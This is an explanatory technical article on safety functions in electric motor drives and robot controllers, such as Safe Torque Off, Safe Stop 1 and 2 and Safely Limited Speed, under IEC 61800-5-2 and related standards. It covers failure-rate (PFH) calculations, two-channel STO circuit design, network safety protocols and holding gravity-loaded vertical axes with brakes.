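# Safe Torque Off, Safely Limited Speed and other safety functions in motor drives and robot controllers

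## Motor drives, safe states and how a safety function is rated

Safe Torque Off, Safely Limited Speed and similar functions in electric motor drives and robot controllers protect people who work near machine tools, robots, paper machines, centrifuges, cranes and conveyors. Safe Torque Off cuts off the energy that lets a motor produce torque, its turning force. Safely Limited Speed checks that a motor stays below a set speed and triggers a stop if it does not. These functions act regardless of what the machine's ordinary software commands. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines 17 of them for drives in its standard IEC 61800-5-2, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) requires related ones for industrial robots in ISO 10218.

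The simplest protection is to cut a machine's power before anyone reaches in, but often the work doesn't allow it. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, gives the example of a machine tool whose operator must measure positions by hand during setup. Without power, the machine would lose its exact position. The motor therefore stays powered while the operator works beside it with the guard open, so something other than the guard has to protect the operator.

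### The drive and its two parts

A drive is the power electronics and control that feed a motor and set its torque, speed or position. In the common type, the frequency inverter, a rectifier turns alternating current from the mains into direct current, a capacitor smooths it, and an inverter turns it back into alternating current at the voltage and frequency the motor needs at that moment. The inverter switches power transistors on and off in patterns that a microprocessor computes, and these patterns create a rotating magnetic field that turns the motor. Some drives can also brake the motor. Energy then flows from the motor back into the drive, which returns it to the mains or turns it into heat in a resistor.

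The drive follows commands from a source such as a program, an operator at a panel or a learned model, here loosely called commanding software. Ordinary drive control can hold a motor still or cap its speed. *Variable Speed Drives And the Functional Safety Of Machinery* (2019), a guide from the British trade association GAMBICA, explains that such a cap does not count as protection because, in most drives, the electronics and software behind it have not been developed and checked to a functional safety standard. A fault that makes the motor speed up or reverse could also disable the cap.

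The safety part is therefore a separate piece of the drive. In the typical arrangement that Werner and colleagues describe, two sensors on the motor feed two processors. Each processor calculates speed and position independently, the two compare results, and either one can stop the switching patterns from reaching the transistors. Some manufacturers use one sensor with extra checks on it. Safe Torque Off needs much less than this because it requires no measurements.

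Before IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, engineers mostly kept programmable devices out of safety functions because nobody could predict all the ways they might fail. They used switches, relays and contactors (heavy electrically operated switches) instead. A machine builder can still add an external speed monitor and a contactor to an ordinary drive, but these may react too late if the motor accelerates very fast.

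### Safe states and stop categories

A safety function is a function whose failure could immediately raise the risk of injury. It usually runs from a sensor, such as a switch on a guard door, through some logic to the device that stops the motion. The drive often performs only the last part, which the 2016 edition of IEC 61800-5-2 therefore calls a "safety sub-function". The 2007 edition called it a safety function, and many engineers still do.

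A safety function brings the machine to its safe state when a limit is exceeded or when the safety part detects a fault in itself. The two triggers may need different reactions, because a fault may have disabled parts of the drive, possibly including those needed for controlled braking. For most machinery the safe state is a motor without power, and all the worked examples of Werner and colleagues rely on this. The obvious exception is a raised load held up by its motor.

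IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop removes power immediately, and the motor coasts to a standstill. A category 1 stop brakes the motor under control and then removes power. A category 2 stop brakes the motor and keeps the power on. The matching drive functions are Safe Torque Off (STO), Safe Stop 1 (SS1) and Safe Stop 2 (SS2), respectively. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so that the motor ends up without power.

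Versions of Safe Stop 1 differ in whether they monitor the motor as it brakes. A monitored version removes torque as soon as the motor fails to slow as it should. Another version starts the braking, waits for a set time and then removes torque. Nothing checks the motor during the wait, so it could keep running or even accelerate. Werner and colleagues use the example of a sugar centrifuge that goes out of balance with a drum weighing tons. The monitored version is essential there because a few seconds of acceleration could tear the drum loose.

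### The functions in IEC 61800-5-2

The 2016 edition sorts the functions into stopping, monitoring and output functions. The table follows Werner and colleagues' descriptions. A "specified reaction" is a reaction, such as removing torque, that the manufacturer must state in the drive's documentation.

| Function | What the safety part measures | What limit applies | What happens on a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
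| *Stopping functions* | | | |
| Safe Torque Off (STO) | Nothing | None | No limit to violate; a fault in the shut-off path generally blocks further movement |
| Safe Stop 1 (SS1) | Deceleration, or only elapsed time | A braking ramp, or a set delay | STO if braking departs from the ramp; the timed version notices nothing before the delay ends |
| Safe Stop 2 (SS2) | Deceleration, or only elapsed time | A braking ramp, or a set delay | Specified reaction if braking departs from the ramp; the timed version notices nothing before the delay ends |
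| *Monitoring functions* | | | |
| Safe Operating Stop (SOS) | Position at standstill | Permitted drift from the stopping point | STO |
| Safely Limited Speed (SLS) | Speed | Maximum | Safe stop |
| Safe Speed Range (SSR) | Speed | Minimum and maximum | Specified reaction |
| Safely Limited Acceleration (SLA) | Acceleration or deceleration | Maximum | Safe stop |
| Safe Acceleration Range (SAR) | Acceleration or deceleration | Minimum and maximum | Specified reaction |
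| Safely Limited Torque (SLT) | Torque, or force in a linear motor | Maximum | Specified reaction |
| Safe Torque Range (STR) | Torque, or force in a linear motor | Minimum and maximum | Specified reaction |
| Safely Limited Position (SLP) | Absolute position | One or more end positions | STO or SOS |
| Safely Limited Increment (SLI) | Distance moved since the start command | Maximum step | Safe stop |
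| Safe Direction (SDI) | Movement in the wrong direction | Small permitted distance | Safe stop |
| Safe Motor Temperature (SMT) | Motor temperature | Maximum | Safe stop |
| Safe Cam (SCA) | Position | A set range | No stop; a safe output signal switches off |
| Safe Speed Monitoring (SSM) | Speed | Maximum | No stop; a safe output signal switches off |
| *Output function* | | | |
| Safe Brake Control (SBC) | Nothing | None | No limit to violate; the function sends a safe signal to an external brake |

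Safety functions with "limited" in their names generally detect when the motor exceeds its limit and stop it, rather than bringing it back under the limit. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2*, a page from a German maker of safety equipment, describes a variant for machines with several axes, in which one axis only reports the violation and a higher-level safety controller brakes all of them together. Monitoring functions also don't check whether motion within the limit is correct. Werner and colleagues point out that a drive may still move unexpectedly below a position limit.

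Few buyers will find all 17 functions in one product. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Safety subfunctions according to EN 61800-5-2* (2025), a German manufacturer's manual, covers 13 of them for one drive family. The missing functions include those that limit torque and motor temperature. Functions with the same abbreviation can also behave differently from one drive to the next.

### How often a safety function may fail

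A limit protects people only if the part that enforces it works. The main measure of that part's reliability is PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The abbreviation comes from an older name, "probability of a dangerous failure per hour". *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university text, gives both. A failure is dangerous if it puts the machine into a hazardous state or makes the safety function less likely to work. A drive that stops for no reason has had a safe failure.

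Two scales turn PFH into grades. The safety integrity level (SIL) runs from 1 to 3 for drives, and the performance level (PL) runs from a to e. In both cases the top grade is the most dependable. Their bands line up at the upper end:

- SIL 2 and PL d both require a PFH of at least 10⁻⁷ and below 10⁻⁶.
- SIL 3 and PL e both require a PFH of at least 10⁻⁸ and below 10⁻⁷.

PL b and c together cover the SIL 1 band, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, and PL a is below SIL 1. IEC 61508 also defines SIL 4, but machinery does not normally need that much risk reduction.

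A year has 8,760 hours, so a PFH of 10⁻⁶ means one dangerous failure in about 114 years of continuous operation, and 10⁻⁷ means one in about 1,140 years. SIL 2 covers the range between these two rates, and SIL 3 covers the range from one failure in about 1,140 years to one in about 11,400.

The thousand-year figure describes a large population of devices over their working life, which the standard calculation puts at 20 years. Among 10,000 drives with a PFH of 10⁻⁷, all running around the clock, about nine should fail dangerously each year, but the PFH can't be used to predict which ones. For any single drive, the chance of a dangerous failure over 20 years is about 1.7 percent.

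The calculation uses a model to combine the failure rates of individual components, which come from manufacturers' data or from databases. *Functional safety of machine controls* (IFA, 2017) says that the result can only be an approximation. The model is often a Markov model, which tracks how a system moves between working and failed states. ISO's draft technical report *Safety of machinery* (2026) is devoted to such models. They assume constant failure rates, so they treat a device in its nineteenth year as no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. ISO notes that users have to check that this assumption suits their system.

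The PFH of a complete safety function is the sum of the PFHs of its parts. For example, a door switch, a safety controller and a drive with a PFH of 4 × 10⁻⁸ each are individually within SIL 3, but a safety function that uses all three has a PFH of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is only SIL 2.

One person may stand within reach of as many as 20 hazardous movements, and the sum of the failure probabilities for all of them could be too high for the required grade. ISO 13849-1 now lets designers analyze the hazards from individual machine parts separately. This makes the grades easier to reach, but the person is still exposed to all of the movements.

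### Categories, tests and shared causes

The structure of the safety part largely determines what PFH it can achieve. ISO 13849-1 classifies structures into five categories, which are unrelated to the stop categories. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, so one fault can disable the safety function. Category 1 uses components with a proven record, which raises the highest achievable level from PL b to PL c. Category 2 adds periodic self-tests, but a fault between two tests can still go unnoticed. In Category 3 the function survives any single fault, usually because a second channel takes over, but some faults may stay hidden and a second fault can then disable the function. In Category 4 the function also survives a build-up of undetected faults.

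Hidden faults are the reason that tests matter so much. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures, by rate, that the system's own tests detect:

DC = Σλ_DD / Σλ_D

Here λ_D is the rate of dangerous failures of each part, and λ_DD is the rate of those that the tests detect. If a circuit has 200 dangerous failures per billion hours and its tests detect 180 of them, its diagnostic coverage is 90 percent.

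Some redundant parts of a drive can't be tested without interrupting the machine's work. For these, IEC 61800-5-2 allows one test a year at SIL 2, or PL d with Category 3. At SIL 3 and PL e, it calls for a test every three months in Category 3 and every day in Category 4. Werner and colleagues add that the machine's control system must require the test and prevent further operation if it is overdue, so that operators don't have to remember it.

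Two channels are safer than one only if they fail independently. A common-cause failure is one event that disables both, such as overheating, contamination or a voltage surge. To address this risk, ISO 13849-1 requires designers of Category 2, 3 and 4 systems to score their own designs on eight kinds of countermeasure and reach at least 65 points out of 100. This method is rough, because a score of 65 shows that the designer has taken reasonable precautions but doesn't really measure how often both channels will fail together.

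### Which standard governs what

Five standards recur throughout the subject.

- IEC 61508 sets out the general method for electrical and electronic safety systems in any industry.
- IEC 61800-5-2 applies that method to drives. It tells manufacturers how to design and test the safety part, up to SIL 3, but does not cover whether the commands reaching the drive are valid.
- IEC 62061 is for machine builders who combine sensors, logic and drives into complete safety functions. It uses SIL.
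- ISO 13849-1 does much the same job with PL, and also covers hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical parts.
- ISO 10218 contains the safety requirements for industrial robots and the installations around them. ISO revised it in 2025.

Lundteigen explains that a machine builder can choose between IEC 62061 and ISO 13849-1. Standards for particular types of machine adapt the general standards. In the European Union, the Machinery Directive applies to all of these machines until a new Machinery Regulation replaces it on January 20, 2027. The regulation adds rules on autonomous machines, artificial intelligence and cybersecurity.

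### Faults that PFH does not count

PFH covers random hardware failures, such as a shorted transistor, a stuck contact or a failed sensor. It does not cover systematic failures, which result from errors such as a mistake in the specification or a bug in the software. Such an error is present from the first day in every unit that shares the design, and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. Component databases contain no rate for these failures, and a second channel running the same faulty software offers no protection. Systematic failures can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the instructions or whatever else caused the error.

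IFA warns that even the best failure figures are worthless if a designer has neglected the fundamentals. Software accounts for a large proportion of these faults. The standards call for working practices such as written specifications, tests, and reviews by someone outside the project, as well as technical defenses such as monitoring whether a program runs its steps in the right order. The requirements are stricter for higher grades, so a manufacturer can't earn PL e on a low PFH alone. Still, these are judgments about the care that went into a product, and nobody can convert them into failures per hour.

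Mistakes can also occur after the drive leaves the factory. GAMBICA advises machine builders to check the settings of each safety function and to let only competent staff change them. If a technician enters a speed limit of 2 meters per second where the risk assessment specified 0.2, even a drive rated SIL 3 will enforce the wrong limit.

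## Safe Torque Off in an electronic motor drive

Safe Torque Off (STO) needs only a few circuits between the drive's processor and its power transistors, and it has no limit that a technician could enter wrongly. Many other safety functions end by activating STO, so they depend on these circuits too.

The ACS880-01, an industrial drive from the Swiss manufacturer ABB, is a good example to follow in detail because ABB's *ACS880-01 drives Hardware manual* (2026) devotes a chapter to STO, with wiring diagrams, test procedures and failure rates.

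### From the terminals to the motor

The drive has two STO inputs. The machine builder connects both to a 24-volt supply through a switch, which may be an emergency stop button, the contacts of a safety relay or the output of a safety controller. The drive can run only while both inputs have voltage. A stop then goes as follows:

1. The switch opens.
2. Both inputs lose their voltage.
3. The control unit cuts off the control voltage of the power transistors. With the standard control unit this typically takes 2 milliseconds, and never more than 10.
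4. The control program displays a warning or a fault message.
5. The motor coasts to a standstill.

The motor can run only while the inputs have voltage, so a broken wire or a dead 24-volt supply also stops it. Engineers call this design de-energize-to-trip.

The drive's ordinary software is involved only in step 4. A parameter selects which messages appear, but ABB notes that this parameter doesn't affect the STO function, which overrides everything else the drive does. Closing the switch doesn't restart the motor. The drive waits for a new start command, and depending on its settings it may need a reset first.

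ABB classes the circuit as type A, the IEC 61508 term for parts simple enough that engineers can list all the ways they can fail. An ordinary processor running the drive's motion software would not qualify.

### Six switches and a rotating field

STO can be this simple because an alternating-current motor is hard to turn by accident. The drive's inverter takes in direct current and has three output terminals, one for each motor winding. Each terminal has two power transistors, an upper one that connects it to the positive side of the supply and a lower one that connects it to the negative side.

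With one transistor of each pair switched on, there are eight combinations. Two of them connect all three terminals to the same side, so no voltage drives current through the windings. Each of the other six produces a magnetic field in a different direction, 60 degrees from the next. When the drive steps through these six in the right order, the field turns and pulls the rotor around. In practice, the drive uses pulse-width modulation to turn the field smoothly, switching between neighboring combinations thousands of times a second and varying how long it spends in each.

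A motor with one pair of magnetic poles needs its field to turn 50 times a second to run at about 3,000 revolutions per minute. The drive must therefore repeat the whole switching sequence 50 times a second to keep producing torque. If the sequence freezes, the field stops turning. GAMBICA points out that a single transistor that conducts by mistake produces no torque while STO is active, and that even several transistors stuck on or off can't keep the motor turning. In a direct-current motor with brushes, the brushes do the switching mechanically, so a single transistor stuck on could run the motor at full speed.

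Many failures of the control software therefore end in no torque even before STO acts. If the processor crashes, its outputs stay at fixed levels or switch off. If it scrambles the sequence, the field jumps about and the motor shudders or stalls. The dangerous software failures are those in which the processor keeps producing a valid pattern for the wrong speed or direction. STO also covers these because it blocks the pattern after the software has produced it. Nidec's *Machine safety functions in variable speed drives* (2017), an article from a motor and drive manufacturer, describes the failure that designers have to make extremely unlikely, in which the full switching pattern reaches the transistors when STO should have blocked it.

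### Two channels that block the pulses

Drive manufacturers rarely publish their STO circuits, but chipmakers publish designs for them to copy. One is Texas Instruments' *TUEV-Assessed Safe Torque Off (STO) Reference Design for Industrial Drives (IEC 61800-5-2)*. It acts on the six gate drivers, the chips that amplify the processor's signals enough to switch the power transistors.

Each gate driver needs two power supplies. A 3.3-volt supply feeds the side that receives the processor's signal, and an electrically isolated supply of +15 and −8 volts feeds the side that switches the transistor. The first STO input controls an electronic switch that cuts the 3.3-volt supply. The second controls another switch that cuts the 24-volt supply from which a converter makes the isolated voltages. If either supply is cut, the power transistors stay off whatever the processor sends, so STO fails only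 if both channels fail.

A microcontroller tests both switches while the motor runs, to find a failure in one channel before the other fails too. It turns each switch off for 200 microseconds and checks that the voltage behind it drops. On the 3.3-volt side, a small capacitor keeps the gate drivers supplied during the test, so the motor doesn't lose torque. If a switch is stuck on, the microcontroller shuts down both channels.

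The German testing organization TÜV SÜD assessed this architecture as generally suitable for SIL 3 and PL e. Texas Instruments excludes the microcontroller and its software, the PFH calculation and the analysis of common-cause failures from the design, leaving them to the drive manufacturer.

The ACS880-01 uses a simpler comparison, in which the drive trips if its two channels are in different states for more than 200 milliseconds, with a fault code that identifies the channel. The motor has lost torque by then, because losing either input removes it. At the first start-up, the machine builder has to test this by opening one input at a time, confirming that the motor coasts to a stop, and then giving a start command to confirm that the motor does not start. ABB requires the same test after any change to the wiring, the settings or the drive's firmware, and a competent person has to sign the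 report.

### Stop requests by wire

The wires between the switch and the drive can also fail. A short circuit between a 24-volt wire and an STO input keeps that input energized after the switch opens, and ABB warns that this is a dangerous fault. If the fault affects both inputs, the drive never receives the STO request.

Safety controllers check for such faults with test pulses. The controller switches its output off for less than a millisecond and reads the voltage on the line. If the voltage doesn't drop, something else is feeding the wire. By pulsing the two channels at different times, the controller can also detect a short between them. The drive has to ignore these pulses, or every test would stop the motor. The ACS880-01 tolerates interruptions of up to 1 millisecond. The Texas Instruments design filters out pulses shorter than 1 millisecond and treats any loss of voltage longer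 than 2 milliseconds as a stop request. It also uses the pulses to test its own input circuits. If no pulse comes through an input circuit for more than 4 milliseconds, the microcontroller treats the circuit as stuck and shuts off the drive's output.

A plain emergency stop button can't send test pulses, so ABB recommends either a safety relay that monitors the wiring or shielded, separated cables that make a short unlikely. SEW-Eurodrive's *STO safety concept* describes another arrangement, in which the safety controller interrupts both the 24-volt line and its return. A stray voltage on the 24-volt line then can't hold the input on, because the return is disconnected.

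### Stop requests by network

A production line may have dozens of drives, and running two safety wires to each one soon becomes expensive. Many drives can instead receive the request over the same network that carries their ordinary commands. ABB sells plug-in modules for two safety protocols, PROFIsafe and CIP Safety. The module takes the place of the switch at the drive. *Drive functions* (2013), a manual for another family of drives, lists terminals, PROFIsafe or both as options for the machine builder.

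An ordinary network can lose a message, delay it, repeat it, corrupt it or deliver it to the wrong device. PROFIsafe doesn't try to make the network more reliable. Its designers treat the cables, switches and network chips as a "black channel" about which they assume nothing, and put all the checks into the safety controller at one end and the safety part of the drive at the other:

- Both ends keep a running count of messages, so a lost, repeated or out-of-order message has the wrong number.
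- A checksum, a number calculated from the contents of the message, reveals corrupted data.
- An address unique to each connection exposes messages meant for another drive.
- A watchdog timer in the drive restarts with every valid new message. If it runs out, the drive activates STO.

The watchdog triggers a stop when valid messages stop arriving, just as a loss of voltage does on a wired input, but it takes longer. If the watchdog runs for 100 milliseconds and the network fails just after a valid message, a motor at 1,500 revolutions per minute makes two and a half more turns under power before the drive reacts. The machine builder has to include this delay when calculating how far from the machine a guard or light curtain must be.

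These checks catch accidental errors but do little against an attacker who knows the protocol, since anyone with the right parameters can calculate a valid checksum. The drive standard, IEC's *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* (2016), excludes cybersecurity from its scope, and ABB says STO is ineffective against deliberate sabotage or misuse.

### A worked PFH calculation

Two channels, regular tests and a limited service life are the main ingredients of the PFH calculation. For two identical channels with diagnostics, the formula in IEC 62061 comes to:

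PFH = (1 − β)² × [λ² × DC × T₂ + λ² × (1 − DC) × T₁] + β × λ

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures in one channel, DC is the diagnostic coverage, and β is the share of failures that disable both channels at once. T₂ is the time between diagnostic tests, and T₁ is the service life or the interval between full inspections, whichever is shorter.

This example uses illustrative values, not ABB's. Each channel of the circuit has 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 228 years. The tests run once a day and detect 90 percent of these failures, and 2 percent of failures affect both channels. The drive stays in service for 20 years, which is 175,200 hours.

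| How the safety function fails | Calculation | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A test would have found the first failure, but the second channel fails before the test | 0.98² × (5 × 10⁻⁷)² × 0.9 × 24 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹² |
| The tests can't detect the first failure, and the second channel fails later | 0.98² × (5 × 10⁻⁷)² × 0.1 × 175,200 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One event disables both channels | 0.02 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
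| **Total** | | **1.4 × 10⁻⁸** |

The total is about one dangerous failure in 8,000 years, well within SIL 3. The first row is tiny because, on average, a test finds a detectable failure within half a day, while an undetectable one lasts for half of the 20 years. About 70 percent of the total comes from the last row, where redundancy doesn't help.

A designer therefore gains more by keeping β low than by testing more often or improving the tests. Testing once a year instead of once a day raises the total only to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, and better tests that find 99 percent of failures lower it only to 1.0 × 10⁻⁸. But if β is 10 percent instead of 2, the total rises to 5.4 × 10⁻⁸. Analog Devices' *Musings on a 1oo2 Architecture*, which examines a related formula in IEC 61508, makes the same point. ("1oo2" means "one out of two", meaning that either channel alone can stop the machine.) With a β of 10 percent,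 a second channel makes the function roughly ten times safer, whereas a calculation that ignored common causes would suggest a hundred or a thousand times.

The choice of formula matters about as much as the inputs. Lundteigen gives a simplified formula that counts only undetected failures, assuming that the machine stops automatically whenever a test detects a failure. With the same inputs, it gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, a tenth of the earlier result. The longer formula is more conservative about common causes. If one event has disabled both channels, detecting it may not help, because neither channel can carry out the stop. Where the automatic stop can't be assumed, Lundteigen says the calculation should use the full rate of dangerous failures, which gives 5.2 × 10⁻⁸. All three results are below the SIL 3 ceiling of 10⁻⁷, but the highest is nearly 40 times the lowest for the same hypothetical hardware.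 A buyer therefore needs to know how manufacturers calculated their PFH figures before comparing them.

For the ACS880-01, ABB gives a PFH between 2.84 × 10⁻⁹ and 3.24 × 10⁻⁹, depending on the drive's size and voltage. The function is rated SIL 3 and PL e, with a Category 3 structure, diagnostic coverage of at least 90 percent and a service life of 20 years. The lowest PFH is a fifth of the illustrative result and corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 40,000 years. It is about 3 percent of the dangerous failure rate that SIL 3 allows for a complete safety function, which leaves most of the allowance for the door switch and the logic.

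ABB's figure applies only if the machine builder uses both inputs. The analysis excludes short circuits on the printed circuit board, as the standards permit, and covers single failures but not an accumulation of them. ABB's safety data also give common-cause failure as 80, which fits the points system of ISO 13849-1 but is not a value of β. Outsiders therefore can't check the figure just by putting ABB's numbers into the formula.

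Annex B of IEC 61800-5-2 contains a worked STO example. It divides the drive into two subsystems, builds a Markov model of each and derives a PFH for STO from the results. Dividing the drive helps to show what the two channels share, such as a power supply. Texas Instruments requires two independent protection circuits wherever a single supply feeds both channels.

### Comparison with contactors

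Before drives had STO, machine builders usually removed torque with contactors, either between the drive and the motor or between the mains and the drive. GAMBICA describes problems with both positions.

Most contactors can safely interrupt current only at the mains frequency of 50 or 60 hertz. Alternating current at 50 hertz passes through zero 100 times a second, and the arc between the opening contacts can go out at each zero. A drive turning a motor slowly may supply current at 2 hertz, which passes through zero only four times a second. The arc can then last long enough to start a fire or damage the drive. The usual remedy is to switch off the drive's output before opening the contactor.

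A contactor on the mains side avoids this problem but cuts power to the drive, which then has to recharge its internal capacitor before it can restart the motor. This delay is a nuisance on a machine whose operator opens the guard every few minutes.

With STO, the transistors end the current smoothly, without an arc, and the rest of the drive stays powered and ready. Schneider Electric, a French manufacturer, says eliminating external contactors also lowers the system's cost and shortens its response time.

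Contactors also wear out, whereas the STO circuit in the ACS880-01 has no moving contacts. Lundteigen gives the example of a circular saw with a type of contactor of which 10 percent would fail dangerously within 2 million operations. The average time to a dangerous failure is almost 55,000 years if the operator opens the door once a day, but 57 years if the door opens once a minute during a 16-hour working day, a rate that Lundteigen admits is a bit unrealistic. At the higher rate, using two contactors, either of which can cut the power, gives a PFH of 5.2 × 10⁻⁸, assuming that 10 percent of failures affect both. This is about 18 times ABB's lowest figure for STO.

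The testing rules also differ. European certification bodies recommend testing two-channel systems with electromechanical outputs every month at SIL 3 and every 12 months at SIL 2. For the drive's own STO circuit, ABB sets a maximum test interval of 20 years, equal to its service life, if the function is used frequently. A relay that sends the stop request may still need monthly or yearly tests.

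### Coasting motors and live terminals

The drive takes 2 milliseconds to remove torque, but the motor may take much longer to stop. If a motor turning at 1,500 revolutions per minute slows down evenly over 20 seconds, it makes another 250 turns after the drive removes the torque. Schneider Electric says STO is meant to prevent an unintended start rather than to stop a motor, and tells users to stay out of the machine until it has coasted to a stop. Where coasting is dangerous, the machine needs Safe Stop 1 instead. A raised load also needs a mechanical brake.

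STO also leaves voltage on the drive's main and auxiliary circuits. An operator may clean the machine or clear a jam under STO, but an electrician must isolate the drive from its supply before working on it or the motor. A permanent-magnet motor also generates voltage for as long as it turns.

ABB gives two more warnings about how machine builders use STO. First, if a motor has two windings fed by separate drives, or a machine uses several drives connected in parallel, STO has to act on every drive. Otherwise, the remaining one can still produce torque. Second, a drive without power can't detect that someone has opened and closed the STO circuit. If the circuit is closed and a continuous start signal is present when the power returns, the motor may start without a new command.

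### The jerk from two shorted transistors

STO also can't switch off a transistor that has failed as a short circuit, because it conducts whether or not its gate driver has power. One shorted transistor does not complete a circuit through the motor, but two can if one is an upper transistor and the other is a lower transistor connected to a different motor terminal. Direct current then flows through the windings until the overcurrent protection acts, a fuse blows or the inverter destroys itself.

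This current creates a stationary magnetic field. According to Nidec, an ordinary induction motor produces no torque in this situation. The rotor of a permanent-magnet motor, however, turns to line up with the field, as a compass needle does, and then stops.

The number of magnetic poles limits how far it can swing. In a motor with p pairs of poles, the magnetic pattern repeats p times around the circle, so one repeat takes up 360/p degrees. The rotor can be at most half a repeat away from the nearest point of alignment:

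maximum jerk = 180° / p

ABB gives this limit for permanent-magnet motors and half of it for synchronous reluctance motors, whose rotors work without magnets. *Drive functions* gives the same limit for rotary permanent-magnet motors and a limit of one pole width for linear ones. A Schneider Electric manual lists 60 degrees for a motor with three pole pairs, which matches this limit.

With four pole pairs, the jerk can reach 45 degrees, an eighth of a turn. If the motor drives a screw that advances 10 millimeters per turn, the machine's slide moves by at most 1.25 millimeters. A motor with 20 pole pairs jerks by at most 9 degrees, but if it turns a one-meter arm directly, without gears, the end of the arm can move about 16 centimeters. A machine builder who can't accept that movement could put a contactor between the drive and the motor, since an open contact interrupts the current whatever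 state the transistors are in.

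## Stopping and holding a vertical axis

A load held up by a motor falls when the motor loses torque, unless something else holds it. An axis is a direction in which a machine can move a part. *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), an information sheet from DGUV, the umbrella organization of Germany's accident insurers, covers axes on which gravity can pull the part down. Its examples include robots that lift engines and gears, jointed robot arms and the vertical axes of machining centers. When such an axis stands still, a single brake inside the motor usually holds it.

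### The fall while the brake closes

In the usual design, springs press the brake's friction lining against a disc, and an electric current holds the brake open while the motor works. Cutting the current closes the brake, so it also closes in a power failure. But it takes time. The ACS880-01 can remove torque in 2 milliseconds, whereas a brake may need 50 or 100, and nothing holds the load in between. If the load starts from rest and falls freely for a time t, it covers a distance of

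s = ½ × g × t²

A load falling freely at 9.81 m/s² drops 12 millimeters in 50 milliseconds and 49 millimeters in 100. By then it is moving at almost 1 meter per second. A brake that can hold twice the load's weight needs another 49 millimeters to stop it, for a total drop of about 10 centimeters.

A load that starts from rest can fall no farther than it would in free fall. In practice it accelerates more slowly because it has to turn the motor as it falls. Suppose a 100-kilogram load hangs from a screw that advances 10 millimeters per turn, and the rotating parts have a moment of inertia of 0.001 kg·m². These parts resist acceleration like an extra 395 kilograms, so the load accelerates at a fifth of g and falls only 10 millimeters in 100 milliseconds. If the load was already descending at 0.5 meters per second, it falls another 50 millimeters in that time.

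In a planned stop, the drive can avoid nearly all of this by holding the load until the brake has closed and only then removing torque, but a drive that has just failed can't do that.

### Safe Stop 1 when the drive doesn't brake

In SS1-t, the timed version of Safe Stop 1 (SS1), the ordinary control brakes the motor and the safety part needs only a timer. SEW-Eurodrive's *SS1-t (safe stop 1 with time control according to EN 61800-5-2)* describes a simple implementation in which the drive receives a command to slow down and a safety relay opens the STO input after a fixed delay.

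In the ramp-monitored version, STO activates at standstill or as soon as the deceleration goes outside its limit, according to SEW-Eurodrive's *SS1-r*. The standard also allows a third version, in which the safety part itself controls the braking. Apfeld, Zilligen and Köhler (2014) knew of no product that used it when they wrote *Safe drive controls with frequency converters*, an earlier edition of the guide by Werner and colleagues.

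If a load is descending at 0.5 meters per second when the stop request arrives, and the drive should slow it by 1 meter per second every second, the load should stop after 0.5 seconds. In this example, SS1-t removes the motor's torque 0.6 seconds after the request, whatever the speed. SS1-r removes the torque as soon as the actual speed is 0.05 meters per second above the intended speed at that moment.

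| What the ordinary control does | State of the load when SS1-t removes torque | State of the load when SS1-r removes torque |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes correctly | At rest after 125 mm | At rest after 125 mm |
| Keeps the speed constant | After 0.6 s and 300 mm, still moving at 0.5 m/s | After 0.05 s and 25 mm, still moving at 0.5 m/s |
| Accelerates by 2 m/s every second | After 0.6 s and 660 mm, moving at 1.7 m/s | After 0.017 s and 9 mm, moving at 0.53 m/s |

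These figures are illustrative and exclude the safety part's reaction time. In the last two rows, the load is still moving when the torque disappears, and from then on only the mechanical brake can stop it. If the brake takes 100 milliseconds to close and the load falls freely until then, in the worst case under SS1-t it drops another 22 centimeters and is moving at 2.7 meters per second when the brake closes.

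Ramp monitoring therefore detects a failed stop early but can't supply the missing braking. Apfeld and colleagues point out that all the drives they knew had a single-channel power section. Two processors may both detect that the load isn't slowing down, but the drive has only one inverter to slow it, and a single fault there can weaken or end the braking. Duplicating the control and power sections still wouldn't help in a power failure.

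The choice of SS1 version can also affect other safety functions. Schneider Electric's *SS1*, a manual page for a safety module, describes SS1 as the fallback for the functions that limit speed and direction.

### Holding the load under power

Safe Stop 2 (SS2) brakes the motor in the same way but leaves it powered, and Safe Operating Stop (SOS) then monitors the standstill. Apfeld and colleagues give the example of a vertical axis that stops when someone opens a guard. The motor holds the load in place, and the machine can resume from the same position once the guard is closed.

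The ordinary position control holds the load, while the safety function only compares the load's position with the point where it stopped and activates STO if the load drifts too far. This ends the danger on a horizontal axis, but on a vertical axis it also removes any torque still supporting the load, so the brake must close immediately. Suppose the permitted drift is 2 millimeters and the holding torque disappears completely. A freely falling load travels that far in 20 milliseconds. If the brake then takes 100 milliseconds to close, the load has fallen 71 millimeters in total before the brake begins to act.

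Removing torque makes sense here even though it lets the load fall, because the safety part often can't determine why the load moved. A faulty control could be driving it down faster than gravity would, or up into someone's arm. STO prevents both, and a brake can stop the fall.

A power failure defeats SS2 and SOS more directly, and how quickly depends on where the drive's control electronics get their power. In some drives, the electronics draw power from the capacitor between the rectifier and the inverter. The capacitor is still charged when the mains fails, and the braking motor can feed more energy into it, so the drive can often complete a controlled stop. The drive needs a braking resistor to absorb the surplus energy, because the mains can no longer take it. In other drives, the electronics run on the mains or on a separate 24-volt supply. If that supply fails and there is no backup,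 the motor loses torque immediately and a hanging load drops. Apfeld and colleagues note that this also happens in drives with built-in SS1, SS2 and SOS.

### Safe Brake Control and the brake itself

Safe Brake Control (SBC) sends the signal that closes an external brake. The drive can trigger SBC together with STO or when it detects a fault. *SS1 with speed limit activated SBC*, a page from the manual for an ABB safety module, describes a sequence in which the motor slows down under control and the module activates the brake and STO once the speed falls below a set limit. An ordinary drive may also have a brake output, but GAMBICA warns that this output needs additional interlocking if it isn't dependable enough for the application.

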